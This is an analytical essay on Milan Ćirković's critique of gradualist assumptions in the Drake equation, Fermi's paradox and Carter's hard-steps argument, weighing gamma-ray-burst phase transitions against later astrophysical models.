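# Ćirković's critique of uniformitarian assumptions in astrobiology and SETI

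## Gradualism, the Drake equation and Fermi's paradox before 2004

Milan Ćirković argues that astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) rest on an unstated assumption that conditions for life in the Galaxy have been much the same throughout its history. If the young Galaxy was far more hostile to life than it is now, the usual estimates of how many civilizations exist are based on a mistake, and so is the usual surprise at having found none. Ćirković is a Serbian astronomer who published his papers on the subject from the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade.

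Ćirković criticized uniformitarianism, a term he took from geology, in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, published in the journal *Astrobiology* in 2004. He wrote that it "has not shone as a brilliant guiding principle" in astrophysics and cosmology. The word has been used in different senses, and anyone who takes it in the wrong one will think he is attacking something no scientist could give up.

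### Constant laws and constant rates

Charles Lyell published the first volume of his *Principles of Geology* in 1830. He explained the Earth's surface features by causes that geologists can still observe, and held that those causes had always acted with roughly their present strength. Two years later the Cambridge scholar William Whewell named Lyell and his supporters the "Uniformitarians".

The term "uniformitarianism" covered two different claims, which the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould separated in 1965. Methodological uniformitarianism is the claim that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Substantive uniformitarianism is, in Gould's words, "a testable theory of geologic change postulating uniformity of rates or material conditions". Nobody could reason from present evidence to past events without assuming constant laws, but whether rates were constant is an empirical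 question.

Ćirković attacks only the claim about rates, which he often calls gradualism. His argument does not require physics or chemistry to have worked differently ten billion years ago.

Lyell's contemporaries already saw the difference, as Dresow documents in *Lyell, interrupted* (2026), an essay on the history of the term. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, agreed that the laws of nature are constant but thought the rocks showed traces of causes far more intense than any humans have witnessed. Adam Sedgwick complained in 1831 that Lyell had confused the fixed laws of matter with the changeable results of their combination. T. H. Huxley later illustrated the point with a clock. Its action is uniform, but a clockmaker could arrange for its hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular hours, so that regular machinery would produce catastrophes.

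### Two precedents for giving up constant rates

According to Ćirković's review article *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Lyell's school defeated the catastrophists of the nineteenth century so thoroughly that talk of catastrophes carried a stigma, which Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudo-scientific books of the 1950s made worse. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his collaborators proposed that an asteroid or comet had struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs, the ammonites and many other species. Catastrophist explanations then became respectable again, under the name neocatastrophism.

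Dresow shows that strict Lyellian geology was a minority position in the United States and continental Europe through the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that it revived only from the 1940s. In 1929 the American geologist Edward Berry was still protesting, without much hope, against a dominant theory of periodic upheavals. The orthodoxy that Alvarez upset was therefore younger than Ćirković supposes. This barely weakens his argument, which relies on the state of geology after 1980. By then the evidence showed that rare, violent events had shaped life on Earth, and that at least one of them had come from space. A few centuries of observations give almost no information about an event that happens once in tens of millions of years.

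His other precedent comes from cosmology. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state theory, which holds that the universe has no beginning and looks much the same at every epoch. Ćirković grants that it was from many points of view the better theory methodologically. It still lost to the evolutionary models now known as the Big Bang, after a controversy that ran through the 1950s and early 1960s. Defenders of those models had to invoke events and epochs that nobody had ever seen. Ćirković suggests that astrobiology is now in about the same position as cosmology was then.

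This argument is only an analogy, and a limited one. Cosmologists can see the younger universe by looking at distant galaxies, but nobody can observe how often life failed on planets eight billion years ago. The precedent removes any presumption in favour of constant rates, but we cannot infer from it what the rates were.

### An equation without dates

Frank Drake drew up his equation in 1961 to give some structure to the first SETI meeting, at Green Bank in West Virginia. It has no canonical form. Ćirković works with this one:

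N = R∗ · fg · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of civilizations in the Galaxy with which communication is possible |
| R∗ | average number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year |
| fg | fraction of stars that could support life |
| fp | fraction of stars that have planets |
| ne | number of planets per system with suitable conditions for life |
| fl | fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and grows complex |
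| fi | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves |
| fc | fraction of intelligent species that become able and willing to communicate between the stars |
| L | average lifetime of a technological civilization, in years |

The product of the factors from R∗ to fc is the number of communicating civilizations that appear per year. Multiplying this rate by L gives the number that exist at any one time. Similarly, a university that admits 1,000 students a year to four-year courses has 4,000 students. This calculation works only in a steady state, in which civilizations appear and disappear at equal average rates, so that their number stays about constant. If the university opened only two years ago, it has 2,000 students, because none of its students have had time to graduate.

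All eight factors in the equation are constant over time. The fraction fl, for example, is the same for a planet that formed ten billion years ago as for one that formed yesterday. Ćirković calls this the equation's "lack of temporal structure". A common way of rewriting the equation makes the assumption explicit. Since R∗ is hard to measure directly, many authors replace R∗L with n∗L/t₀, where n∗ is the number of stars in the Galaxy now and t₀ is its age, about 12 billion years. This assumes that stars formed at a constant rate, which they did not. Ćirković concedes that this error does SETI little harm, because the early bursts of star formation produced stars poor in the heavy elements that planets need. He worries more about treating the fractions as constant, especially fl, which in his own toy model jumps upward late in Galactic history.

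Ćirković says he is criticising the use of the Drake equation as a guide to research programmes and investments, and he points out that both supporters and opponents of SETI argue from it. In the 1970s such arguments produced estimates of a million to a billion advanced societies in the Milky Way. He had thus anticipated the obvious reply that nobody should take the equation so seriously. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) give grounds for that reply in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, where they stress that Drake meant the equation as a guide to discussion. It would not need a time axis for that purpose, but it does need one when people use its result to estimate how long a search will take.

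Others now share Ćirković's diagnosis. Madau (2023), in *Beyond the Drake Equation*, cites the 2004 paper on the equation's missing time structure and replaces the first part of the product with differential equations that follow the formation of stars, heavy elements and planets near the Sun through time. The title of *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) indicates a similar change. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, object that the Drake formula yields only a steady-state average, and build a model in which each planet passes at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age". But their model still applies the same rates to every planet, regardless of when it formed, and each planet evolves independently, so the model leaves out disasters that strike many planets at once.

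### Fermi's paradox as a comparison of timescales

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Fermi's paradox, as later writers developed it, is the conflict between the Galaxy's great age and size and the absence of any sign of other civilizations. In 1975 Michael Hart argued from what he called "Fact A", that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth now, to the conclusion that no other technological civilization exists in the Galaxy. Frank Tipler reached the same conclusion in 1980 through an argument about self-replicating probes, machines that would land in a planetary system, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies to other systems.

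The argument is strong because colonizing the Galaxy would take a small fraction of the Earth's age. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. Vidal and colleagues divide the age of the Earth by this figure and get 4,500 successive crossings. Ships must stop and colonies need time to grow, so Ćirković estimates that colonizing the Galaxy would take 10^6 to 10^8 years. Even the upper end of that range is about a fiftieth of the Earth's age. A single civilization with the means and the inclination would be enough.

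Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed these figures in the early 1980s, arguing that a long-lived civilization must have slow population growth and so might take as long as the Galaxy has existed to settle it. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) took the motion of stars into account. They found that settlement crosses the Galaxy within 300 million years, however slow or short-ranged the ships are, because stars carry their settlements with them, the fastest at about 100 kilometres per second. That is three times Ćirković's upper figure but still short compared with the Galaxy's age.

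The same authors deny, however, that Hart's conclusion follows. If settlements die out after a time, the Galaxy can reach a steady state in which many habitable systems are unsettled at any given moment, and ours may be one of them. Settlers might even have come here long ago and left traces that geological processes have since erased. Because this answer requires no Galactic catastrophe, it counts against Ćirković's later statement that the naturalist, gradualist and Copernican view taken together "must be wrong", where Copernicanism is the assumption that the Earth and its inhabitants are nothing special. Gradualism is one of several premises behind the paradox, so someone can keep it by giving up another. Ćirković himself sorts the proposed solutions by the premise they give up.

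The silence may also be only apparent. Astronomers have examined very little of the range of possible radio signals. Jason Wright and others, in a calculation that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite, compared the search to checking a small pool's worth of seawater and concluding that the ocean has no dolphins. Spahn and Teufl compute how likely we were to receive a signal in the 65 years or so during which we could have noticed one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability is below 0.42, and it falls below 0.06 if other planets need about as long as the Earth did to produce a technological species. On these estimates, we should expect to have heard nothing. But the estimates cover only signals from within a limited distance. They don't explain the absence of visitors and probes, which was Hart's puzzle and for which the ages of other planets matter a great deal.

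### How much older are other Earths?

For most of the paradox's history, people could only guess at the ages of terrestrial planets. Lineweaver estimated them in 2001 in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals and which stars have gradually produced since the Big Bang. An Earth can't form with too few metals, but a star with too many tends to acquire a giant planet on a close orbit, which would probably have destroyed any young Earth on its way in. Lineweaver used 32 stars known to host such giants to estimate this risk, and assumed that the chance of forming an Earth rises in proportion to metal content. He then combined the two probabilities with the history of star formation and metal build-up in the universe.

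Earth-like planets of Sun-like stars have an estimated average age of 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years. They are on average 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and 74 ± 9% of them are older than Earth. The average gap is 18 times the slow estimate of the colonization time and 1,800 times the fast one. Ćirković made this comparison in his 2009 review and concluded that a Galaxy with millions of planets full of such old civilizations conflicts with what astronomers observe. In 2004, he had used the gap to argue that it was preposterous to expect any communication with civilizations that far ahead of us, since even the simplest multicellular creatures had yet to appear on Earth a billion years ago.

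Ćirković used Lineweaver's figure somewhat loosely. It describes the universe as a whole, but the 2004 paper applies it to the Galactic habitable zone, the part of the Milky Way best suited to life. By 2009 it had become a median age of 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years for Earth-like planets in the Milky Way, with a second paper cited in support. That paper, Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson's *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, models the Milky Way itself and finds a smaller age difference from the Sun. About 75% of the stars suited to complex life are older than the Sun, by roughly one billion years on average. Even this result assumes that complex life takes about four billion years to evolve, which excludes young stars. Without that assumption, only about 30% of the stars are older than the Sun, and the average star is a billion years younger than the Sun.

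Later estimates vary, but most favour an older population. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) also finds about 77% of the candidate stars to be older than the Sun, by an average of 3.13 billion years. For the local universe, *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives a mean age of 7 ± 1 billion years for rocky planets of roughly Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 billion for those of red dwarfs. For temperate rocky planets of K stars (somewhat smaller and cooler than the Sun) within about 330 light years, Madau gets a median age of 6.2 billion years, with 77% older than the solar system. At the low end, Vidal and colleagues report a comparison in which the Sun is younger than only 53 ± 2% of similar stars nearby.

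The figure of 1.8 billion years is thus one estimate in a range from almost nothing to more than three billion, depending on which stars one counts. Fermi's paradox does not depend heavily on the average, because a single early civilization would be enough to raise it, and all of these distributions include many planets with a lead far longer than 100 million years.

The difference between a planet's age and the age of any life on it is more serious. Lineweaver stated the conditions for treating the two as the same. One is that other hazards that change with time, such as supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (brief, very energetic explosions from collapsing massive stars or merging neutron stars), matter less for life than the supply of metals. The 2004 model of the Milky Way already relaxed this condition for supernovae, whose threat in the inner disk was once 20 times what the Earth has faced.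 Ćirković proposed dropping the condition altogether, so that such explosions could hold back complex life across much of the Galaxy until a late phase transition.

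## The 2004 argument: a Drake equation for a Galaxy that changes

Ćirković took the idea of a phase transition from James Annis's 1999 paper *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. Annis supposed that a gamma-ray burst anywhere in the Galaxy kills the land animals on all its planets. Intelligence could then evolve only once the gaps between bursts had grown long enough.

### Annis's falling burst rate

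Astronomers see about 300 gamma-ray bursts a year. Annis shared them out among the billion or so galaxies in the observable universe and got an average of one burst per galaxy every 3 million years. He expected the rate to have fallen over time, because he thought that bursts came from colliding neutron stars, the remains of massive stars, and star formation peaked about 10 billion years ago. He therefore wrote

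r(t) = r(0) exp(−t/τ)

where r(t) is the burst rate in a galaxy of age t, and τ is the time in which the rate falls to about 37% of its earlier value. Annis set τ at 2.5 billion years and the present age at 15 billion. To average one burst per 3 million years, the Galaxy must then have started with one every half a million years, and it now has one roughly every 200 million years.

That is close to Annis's estimate of how long intelligence takes to evolve. He noted that birds and mammals have brains about ten times as massive as those of fish and reptiles of the same body mass. He allowed about 100 million years for land animals of that complexity to appear, and another 100 million for one of them to become intelligent. If every burst restarts the process, intelligence was nearly impossible while bursts were frequent and became possible only recently. Civilizations should now be appearing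 all over the Galaxy, and none has had time to reach us.

The agreement between the two figures depends heavily on the values assumed for τ and the Galaxy's age. Annis says only that his value of τ is plausible, and Ćirković used 5 billion years in a later simulation. With that value, Annis's formula gives one burst per 19 million years today, though Annis does not make this calculation. The interval would not reach 200 million years for almost another 12 billion years, and the chance of getting through the next 200 million years without a burst would be about 1 in 30,000, so we would not expect to be here. With Annis's τ and Ćirković's age of 12 billion years for the Galaxy, the interval is about 75 million years.

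Annis's original values have a different problem. Bursts come at random, so some gaps are much longer than the average. His formula implies that nearly three gaps of 200 million years or more should already have ended at least a billion years ago (again, he does not work this out). He also assumes that bursts would probably not kill an advanced civilization. If land animals existed anywhere during one of those gaps, their descendants could have settled the Galaxy long before now. The falling burst rate makes early civilizations less likely, but a single one would be enough for Fermi's paradox to remain.

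### How far a burst kills

Annis explicitly assumed that bursts are lethal. Later work has described the mechanism. Gamma rays break up nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, the resulting nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and ultraviolet light from the planet's star reaches the surface for up to a decade. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, set the threshold for a mass extinction at 100 kilojoules per square metre, which they say would remove 91% of the ozone. A tenth of that dose would remove 68%.

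These percentages come from atmospheric simulations that Brian Thomas and colleagues published in 2005, and they may overstate the damage. *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* (Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the 68% applies at an altitude of 32 kilometres. The review *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018) cites the same simulations for a loss of about 35% from a typical burst 1 to 2 kiloparsecs away (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). It says only that this may be enough for a mass extinction.

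Spinelli and colleagues put the lethal range of a typical burst at about 1 kiloparsec, and *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) uses the same distance. Piran and Jimenez give a few kiloparsecs for the strong bursts that do most of the damage. These distances are all far below the 14 kiloparsecs that Ćirković, in the 2003 preprint *Cosmic Irony*, gave as the radius of a "lethality zone" for complex life, which would cover most of the Galaxy.

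He took the figure from Scalo and Wheeler's *Astrophysical and Astrobiological Implications of Gamma-Ray Burst Properties* (2002), where it is instead the distance within which a burst could damage the DNA of organisms with complex cells on a planet with a thin atmosphere, such as Mars. Scalo and Wheeler state that they are not specifically concerned with mass extinctions. Their threshold, 500,000 ergs per square centimetre, is one two-hundredth of the dose that Piran and Jimenez use. Since the dose falls with the square of the distance, 14 kiloparsecs for the weaker effect corresponds to 1 kiloparsec for the stronger one, which removes the disagreement with later work. Earth's history also rules out Ćirković's reading. Scalo and Wheeler expect 100 to 500 of their events per billion years. If each had caused a mass extinction, there would have been at least 50 in the last 500 million years,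 but paleontologists count five major ones.

Ćirković is more careful in the 2004 paper. He gives bursts a role only if someone shows that they can cause extinctions over a large part of the Galactic habitable zone.

Piran and Jimenez find a 50% chance that at least one lethal dose from a gamma-ray burst reached a planet at our distance from the Galactic centre in the past 500 million years. Li and Zhang, in *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?* (2015), expect 0.93 lethal doses in that time, and Spinelli and colleagues expect 1.3. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) estimates about one per 500 million years everywhere in the Galaxy, if a proposed population of bursts with very narrow jets exists. The main objection is that long bursts, the most dangerous kind, seem to come mostly from metal-poor stars, which the Milky Way now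 seldom forms. Gowanlock, in *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016), therefore expects long bursts to be rare here, and he found that they sterilized very few of the Galaxy's stars in the last billion years.

The phase transition depends more on the past rate of lethal events than on the present one, and the evidence about the past partly favours Ćirković. Spinelli and colleagues followed star formation and metal content through the Galaxy's history. They find that until about 6 billion years ago, lethal events struck almost all of the disk where planets were common, and that a safer region has since grown between 2 and 8 kiloparsecs from the centre. Piran and Jimenez go further, arguing that life like the Earth's could not have survived anywhere before a redshift of 0.5, about 5 billion years ago. But *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026), a study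 of simulated galaxies, finds no such late improvement. The rate at which life-friendly time accumulates on planets rises with early star formation and then declines, because extinctions empty planets faster than new planets form.

A lethal burst may also do less lasting harm than these studies suppose. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, note that our own ancestors were often shielded. Until about 350 million years ago they lived in water, which blocks gamma rays and ultraviolet, and through most of the age of the dinosaurs they were nocturnal or lived in burrows. A burst could have killed them off during only 100 to 200 million of the last 540 million years, and another lineage would have caught up in about 100 million years. Sade and colleagues argue that bursts hold back land-based intelligence only where they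 come more often than every 100 to 200 million years. Today that happens only in the inner Galaxy, so they conclude that bursts do not contribute significantly to Fermi's paradox.

Sade and colleagues use almost the same threshold as Annis, but they compare it with burst rates for the past billion years. At our distance from the Galactic centre, those rates amount to one lethal burst per 570 million years. A rate three to six times higher would have been enough to hold intelligence back, but Sade and colleagues do not calculate whether the young Galaxy had such a rate. Spinelli and colleagues do model the young Galaxy, but they treat anything above one lethal event per 500 million years as dangerous, which is far too strict by Sade and colleagues' reasoning.

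A range of 1 kiloparsec is also a problem for Ćirković's argument, because bursts with so short a range strike different regions at different times. A burst that kills across the whole Galaxy resets every planet at once, so the civilizations that follow are all about the same age. As short-range bursts become rarer, the Galaxy grows safer on average, but its planets never start again together. Ćirković lists other candidates for a global regulation mechanism, including passages through the spiral arms, and thinks their effects add up, but these would need the same tests.

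### Two corrections to N

In the 2004 paper, Ćirković uses the phase transition to correct the Drake equation, after a first correction unrelated to catastrophes. He writes in the preprint's abstract that the equation relies on "unverifiable and possibly false assumptions". In the published abstract they are only "unverified", which suits a question astronomers have since begun to study.

Ćirković begins with L, the average lifetime of a technological civilization. Supporters of SETI often assumed that L could be very long, which makes N very large. But he doubts that we could exchange signals with a civilization throughout its life. The communication window opens when the civilization develops the necessary technology and closes when it dies out or advances beyond the reach of our methods. He writes ξ for the window's length as a fraction of L, and replaces L in the equation with ξL. If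 civilizations last a million years on average but we could talk to them for only 10,000, ξ is 0.01 and N falls by a factor of 100.

This correction matters only when L means a civilization's whole lifetime. Many authors define L as the time during which a civilization communicates, which already includes the correction.

The second correction raises N. Ćirković supposes that fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which complex life develops, was one in a million for the Galaxy's first 11 billion years and has been 0.9 for the last billion. He sets R∗ at 5 stars a year, ne at 1 and the other four fractions at 0.1 each, which gives N = 5 × 10⁻⁴ × fl × ξL. Someone who assumes a uniform history will average fl over all 12 billion years, although only its present value affects the number of civilizations now.

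| Value of fl | N | N if ξL = 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average as the preprint prints it, 0.072 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ ξL | 3.6 |
| Average recalculated, 0.075 | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ ξL | 3.75 |
| Present value, 0.9 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ ξL | 45 |

The mistake in the average does not affect the argument. Ćirković remarks that an error of this size could decide whether a search is worth doing, since a Galaxy with four civilizations is a much poorer target than one with 45.

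The size of the error depends almost entirely on the date he chose. When fl is negligible before the transition, the present value exceeds the average by the ratio of the Galaxy's age to the time since the transition, here 12 to 1. If the transition happened 6 billion years ago, when the Galaxy becomes safer in the model of Spinelli and colleagues, the ratio is only 2. Every other number in the equation is uncertain by much more than that. Ćirković notes that the discrepancy grows as the transition approaches the present, and that explaining Fermi's paradox also requires a late transition. This is a reason to want a late date, but the burst models do not produce one.

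Even the corrected figure of 45 does not fit a Galaxy that has just gone through a phase transition, because the formula still multiplies by the rate at which new stars form, as if each year's civilizations came from one year's supply of stars. After a transition, planets that had accumulated for billions of years would all become available together. Ćirković's own fractions give about 600 million suitable planets, of which 5.4 million would produce civilizations. If those civilizations appeared evenly over a billion years, 540 would exist at any one time, 12 times his corrected figure. This rough calculation shows that changing fl alone does not make the equation account for how the Galaxy changes over time.

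Ćirković says that the two corrections may partly cancel. They are also connected, because if a recent reset has kept all civilizations close to our own age, few can have advanced beyond our reach. In that case ξ should be close to 1, and the first correction largely disappears. He welcomes this in *Cosmic Irony*, writing that we no longer need to worry about talking to beings a billion years older than us. If the transition did not happen, the window is a serious restriction and nothing offsets it.

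### A steady state that drifts

The obvious defence of the Drake equation is that the Galaxy changes slowly, while civilizations may come and go quickly. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, reduces the equation to the rates at which civilizations appear and end. The average number alive is the first rate divided by the second, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that average. Kipping treats both rates as constant because the Galaxy hardly evolves over 100 million years or less. Even Annis's burst rate, with τ at 2.5 billion years, falls by only 4% in 100 million years.

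Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, add a limit on space. Ćirković had complained that N grows without bound as L does, which is absurd in a finite Galaxy. Kipping and Lewis divide the Galaxy into a fixed number of "seats", which might be planets or star systems, and let new civilizations arise only in empty ones. In a steady state, births in empty seats balance deaths in occupied ones, which gives

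F = λ / (1 + λ)

where F is the fraction of seats occupied and λ is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat. If λ is 15, about 94% of the seats are full. If λ is 0.01, about 1% are. F can never exceed 1, however long civilizations last.

They also reply directly to Ćirković that, whatever happened in the past, civilizations appear at some rate now, and N depends on that rate. They grant that star formation and metal content change over time. But the number of civilizations reaches equilibrium within a few multiples of 1/(λ_B + λ_D), where λ_B and λ_D are the birth and death rates, and this time is never longer than a few average lifetimes. If the Galaxy changes much more slowly than that, a steady state holds at every epoch, though its level changes gradually.

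I find no answer to this for short-lived civilizations, and Ćirković's own example bears it out.

With lifetimes of 100,000 years and a transition a billion years ago, the number of civilizations would have reached equilibrium long ago. The ordinary Drake equation gives Ćirković's corrected figure of 45 when fl has its present value. His critique therefore applies to the use of averages over the Galaxy's history in the equation, not to the equation itself.

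Two points of the 2004 argument still hold. Kipping and Lewis define the present birth rate but don't estimate it, and any estimate has to draw on the Galaxy's history, because civilizations that appear today do so on planets that formed billions of years ago, and their number depends on what has happened to those planets since. The defence also fails for the civilizations that matter most for Fermi's paradox, those that last a billion years or spread from star to star, because their numbers may still be rising.

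Nobody knows λ even roughly, so Kipping and Lewis treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, and F then tends to lie very near 0 or very near 1. They rule out a full Galaxy, with F near 1, because searches have found nothing and because the Earth had no technology for almost all of its history. So a search of 10,000 targets can succeed only if λ is well above 1/10,000 but not much above 1. They call this requirement a fine-tuning problem for SETI optimists, because nothing we know prevents λ from being far smaller. If λ were 10⁻³⁰, a search of all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy would have about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success.

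A phase transition would carry λ through that narrow range, since λ rises from almost nothing as catastrophes become rarer. Kipping and Lewis object that a rapid rise replaces one coincidence with another, because we would have to be living in the middle of it. Ćirković had already offered an answer in *Cosmic Irony*, based on an observation selection effect. Before the transition no intelligent species could evolve, and after it a settled Galaxy would leave no room for newcomers, just as nobody expects to find an unknown stone-age tribe in present-day Europe. Any intelligent species that evolves independently will therefore find itself near the transition. This explains the coincidence of dates if settlement does follow the transition. It does not help if λ is tiny for biological reasons, because the Galaxy would then be as empty without bursts as with them.

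### Putting dates into the calculation

Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, builds on Ćirković's complaint and replaces the Drake equation with a simulation. He points out that the equation is a case of Little's law, a result from queueing theory that holds only in a steady state, and he sees no justification for assuming a steady state for civilizations.

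He gives each simulated civilization a distance D, a date t at which it began to transmit, counted back from the present, and a lifespan T. We can receive its signals now or in the future only if

t − T ≤ D/c

where c is the speed of light. Otherwise its last signal has already passed us. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, a tiny part of the Galaxy's age, so a civilization that began a billion years ago must have kept transmitting for almost a billion years.

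Balbi then varies the distribution of starting dates. Suppose a million civilizations have arisen within 1,000 light years of us over the Galaxy's history. If their starting dates are spread evenly over 10 billion years, they must last about 10,000 years on average for us to expect one detectable civilization, which agrees with the Drake equation. Depending on how the dates cluster, the required lifespan ranges from about 1,000 years to about 10 million. It is longest when most civilizations appeared billions of years before ours.

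Much of this spread has the same cause as the error in Ćirković's example. Balbi's comparison uses the Drake equation with an arrival rate averaged over the whole history. For short-lived civilizations nearby, the present rate would give about the right answer. His method matters more at large distances, where we see the past. Out to a billion light years, with starting dates spread evenly and lifespans of 1,000 years, a tenth of all the civilizations that ever existed would be detectable in principle. That is a million times the Drake figure, and no choice of present-day rates would correct the Drake figure, because most of those detectable civilizations ended long ago.

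Balbi picked his distributions by hand to show how much they matter. He left open which distribution describes the Galaxy and suggested deriving it from models of astrophysical and biological change, as Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić had begun to do with a simulation in 2008.

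## Carter's argument and The Great Silence, 2007 to 2018

In an earlier paper, *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), Vukotić and Ćirković used a simulation to challenge an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter concluded from the date of humanity's appearance that intelligent life is very rare. His argument needs no premise about alien travel or signals, so solving Fermi's paradox would not refute it.

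### Two timescales that nearly agree

Carter compares the lifetime of a star with the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if the star never died. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years. Nobody knows the average evolution time, but on Earth evolution took nearly 5 billion years, about half the Sun's lifetime.

The Sun's supply of hydrogen has no direct connection with the pace of evolution, so the average evolution time could be much shorter than a star's lifetime, much longer, or about the same. Carter thinks it unlikely that two unrelated quantities would be about the same. If evolution were usually much quicker, we should have appeared when the Sun was young, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. He concludes that evolution usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most planets then never produce observers, but the few that do must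 produce them before their star dies, so those observers will find the two times similar.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. He calls an essential step in evolution "hard" if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy in hundreds of throws of a die but hard in a dozen. If evolution requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the average arrival time t̄ is given by

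t̄ / τ = n / (n + 1)

where τ is the time for which the planet stays habitable. With one hard step, observers appear on average halfway through, which matches 5 billion years out of 10. But the Sun is growing brighter, and later climate studies suggested that the Earth will become too hot in about a billion years. We then arrived after five sixths of the available time, which corresponds to five hard steps. Carter accordingly raised his estimate from one or two steps to five, or six if life began on Mars.

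The improbability of each step cancels out of the formula, so the predicted arrival time is the same whether a step takes 10^11 or 10^20 years on average. The argument therefore implies that intelligence is rare, but not how rare it is.

### The objection from changing conditions

Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, reply that Carter treats both timescales as fixed. They trace the mistake to the statement in John Barrow and Frank Tipler's 1986 book on the anthropic principle that "the probability of intelligence increases monotonically with time". They say the argument fails without this assumption.

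Part of Ćirković and colleagues' case is that the fossil record shows no trend towards intelligence, and they parody the sentence by applying it to spiral shells with a pitch angle between 23° and 25°. This does little to weaken Carter's argument, because in his formula the chance of success grows only because more time gives more opportunities, which they accept for any physically possible event. Carter also rejected the idea of evolution as progress, calling it "unduly anthropocentric", as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

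Their physical objection is better. A catastrophe can restart evolution on a planet, so the time available runs from the last one. Life on the young Earth may have begun several times, within 10 to 100 million years each time, before asteroid impacts destroyed it. When the surviving life began would then depend on when the heavy impacts stopped, and we could infer little from that date about how hard it is for life to begin. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that severe global glaciations, which need no cause from space, could have the same effect. Carter had rejected quick evolution because he could think of nothing that would delay it, but repeated catastrophes would do so.

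### The simulation of synchronized evolution

To test the idea, Ćirković and colleagues simulated a galaxy of a million habitable planets, all 12 billion years old. Gamma-ray bursts strike at random and become rarer over time, following Annis's formula but with a decay time of 5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. The program assigns each planet an evolution time between 10^8 and 10^16 years from a log-uniform distribution, in which each tenfold range is equally likely. The lower limit comes from the astrobiologist Christopher McKay's suggestion about planets without plate tectonics, and the upper limit is roughly the lifetime of the Galaxy. Each burst resets a planet's evolution with probability Q. The program counts the planets on which intelligence has appeared at least once.

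When Q is small, the simulation approximates the gradualist picture. When Q is close to 1, the count rises in steps separated by plateaus of about a billion years, because a burst restarts nearly every planet at once. No planet can finish in less than 100 million years, so the count stays flat while bursts are closer together than that, and a longer gap lets many planets finish together. The steps do not depend on the planets having equal ages. In 2007, Vukotić and Ćirković had used Lineweaver's spread of ages and also found long plateaus at a Q of 0.99.

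The simulation shows that a shared cause can correlate the dates at which intelligence appears on different planets. But Carter's argument compares evolution on one planet with the lifetime of that planet's star, and synchronizing the planets does not make evolution faster. Evolution is fast in the simulation because evolution times follow a log-uniform distribution, which puts about 26% of the planets below 12 billion years before any burst has struck. Carter concludes that this share is tiny, so the choice of distribution already contradicts his conclusion. The 2007 paper describes the distribution as uniform, but a truly uniform one would put only about one planet in a million below 12 billion years. No evidence favours either distribution.

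Quick evolution also makes Fermi's paradox worse. If a burst restarted evolution on all million planets and no others followed for 200 million years, about 38,000 planets would produce intelligence in that time. Ćirković and colleagues set Fermi's paradox aside in this paper, but long early gaps between bursts are as much of a problem for this model as for Annis's.

The high values of Q are also doubtful, because Ćirković and colleagues again take 14 kiloparsecs as the lethal range of a burst. At the later estimate of about 1 kiloparsec, one burst covers roughly 0.4% of the Galaxy's disk, so Q would be about 0.004. By their own account, a galaxy with a Q this small behaves much as gradualists suppose.

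### A delay without catastrophes

Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface was at first unfit for them and for some of their necessary predecessors, such as animals. In their account, suitable conditions arose one after another over geological time, and no step in human evolution need have been improbable.

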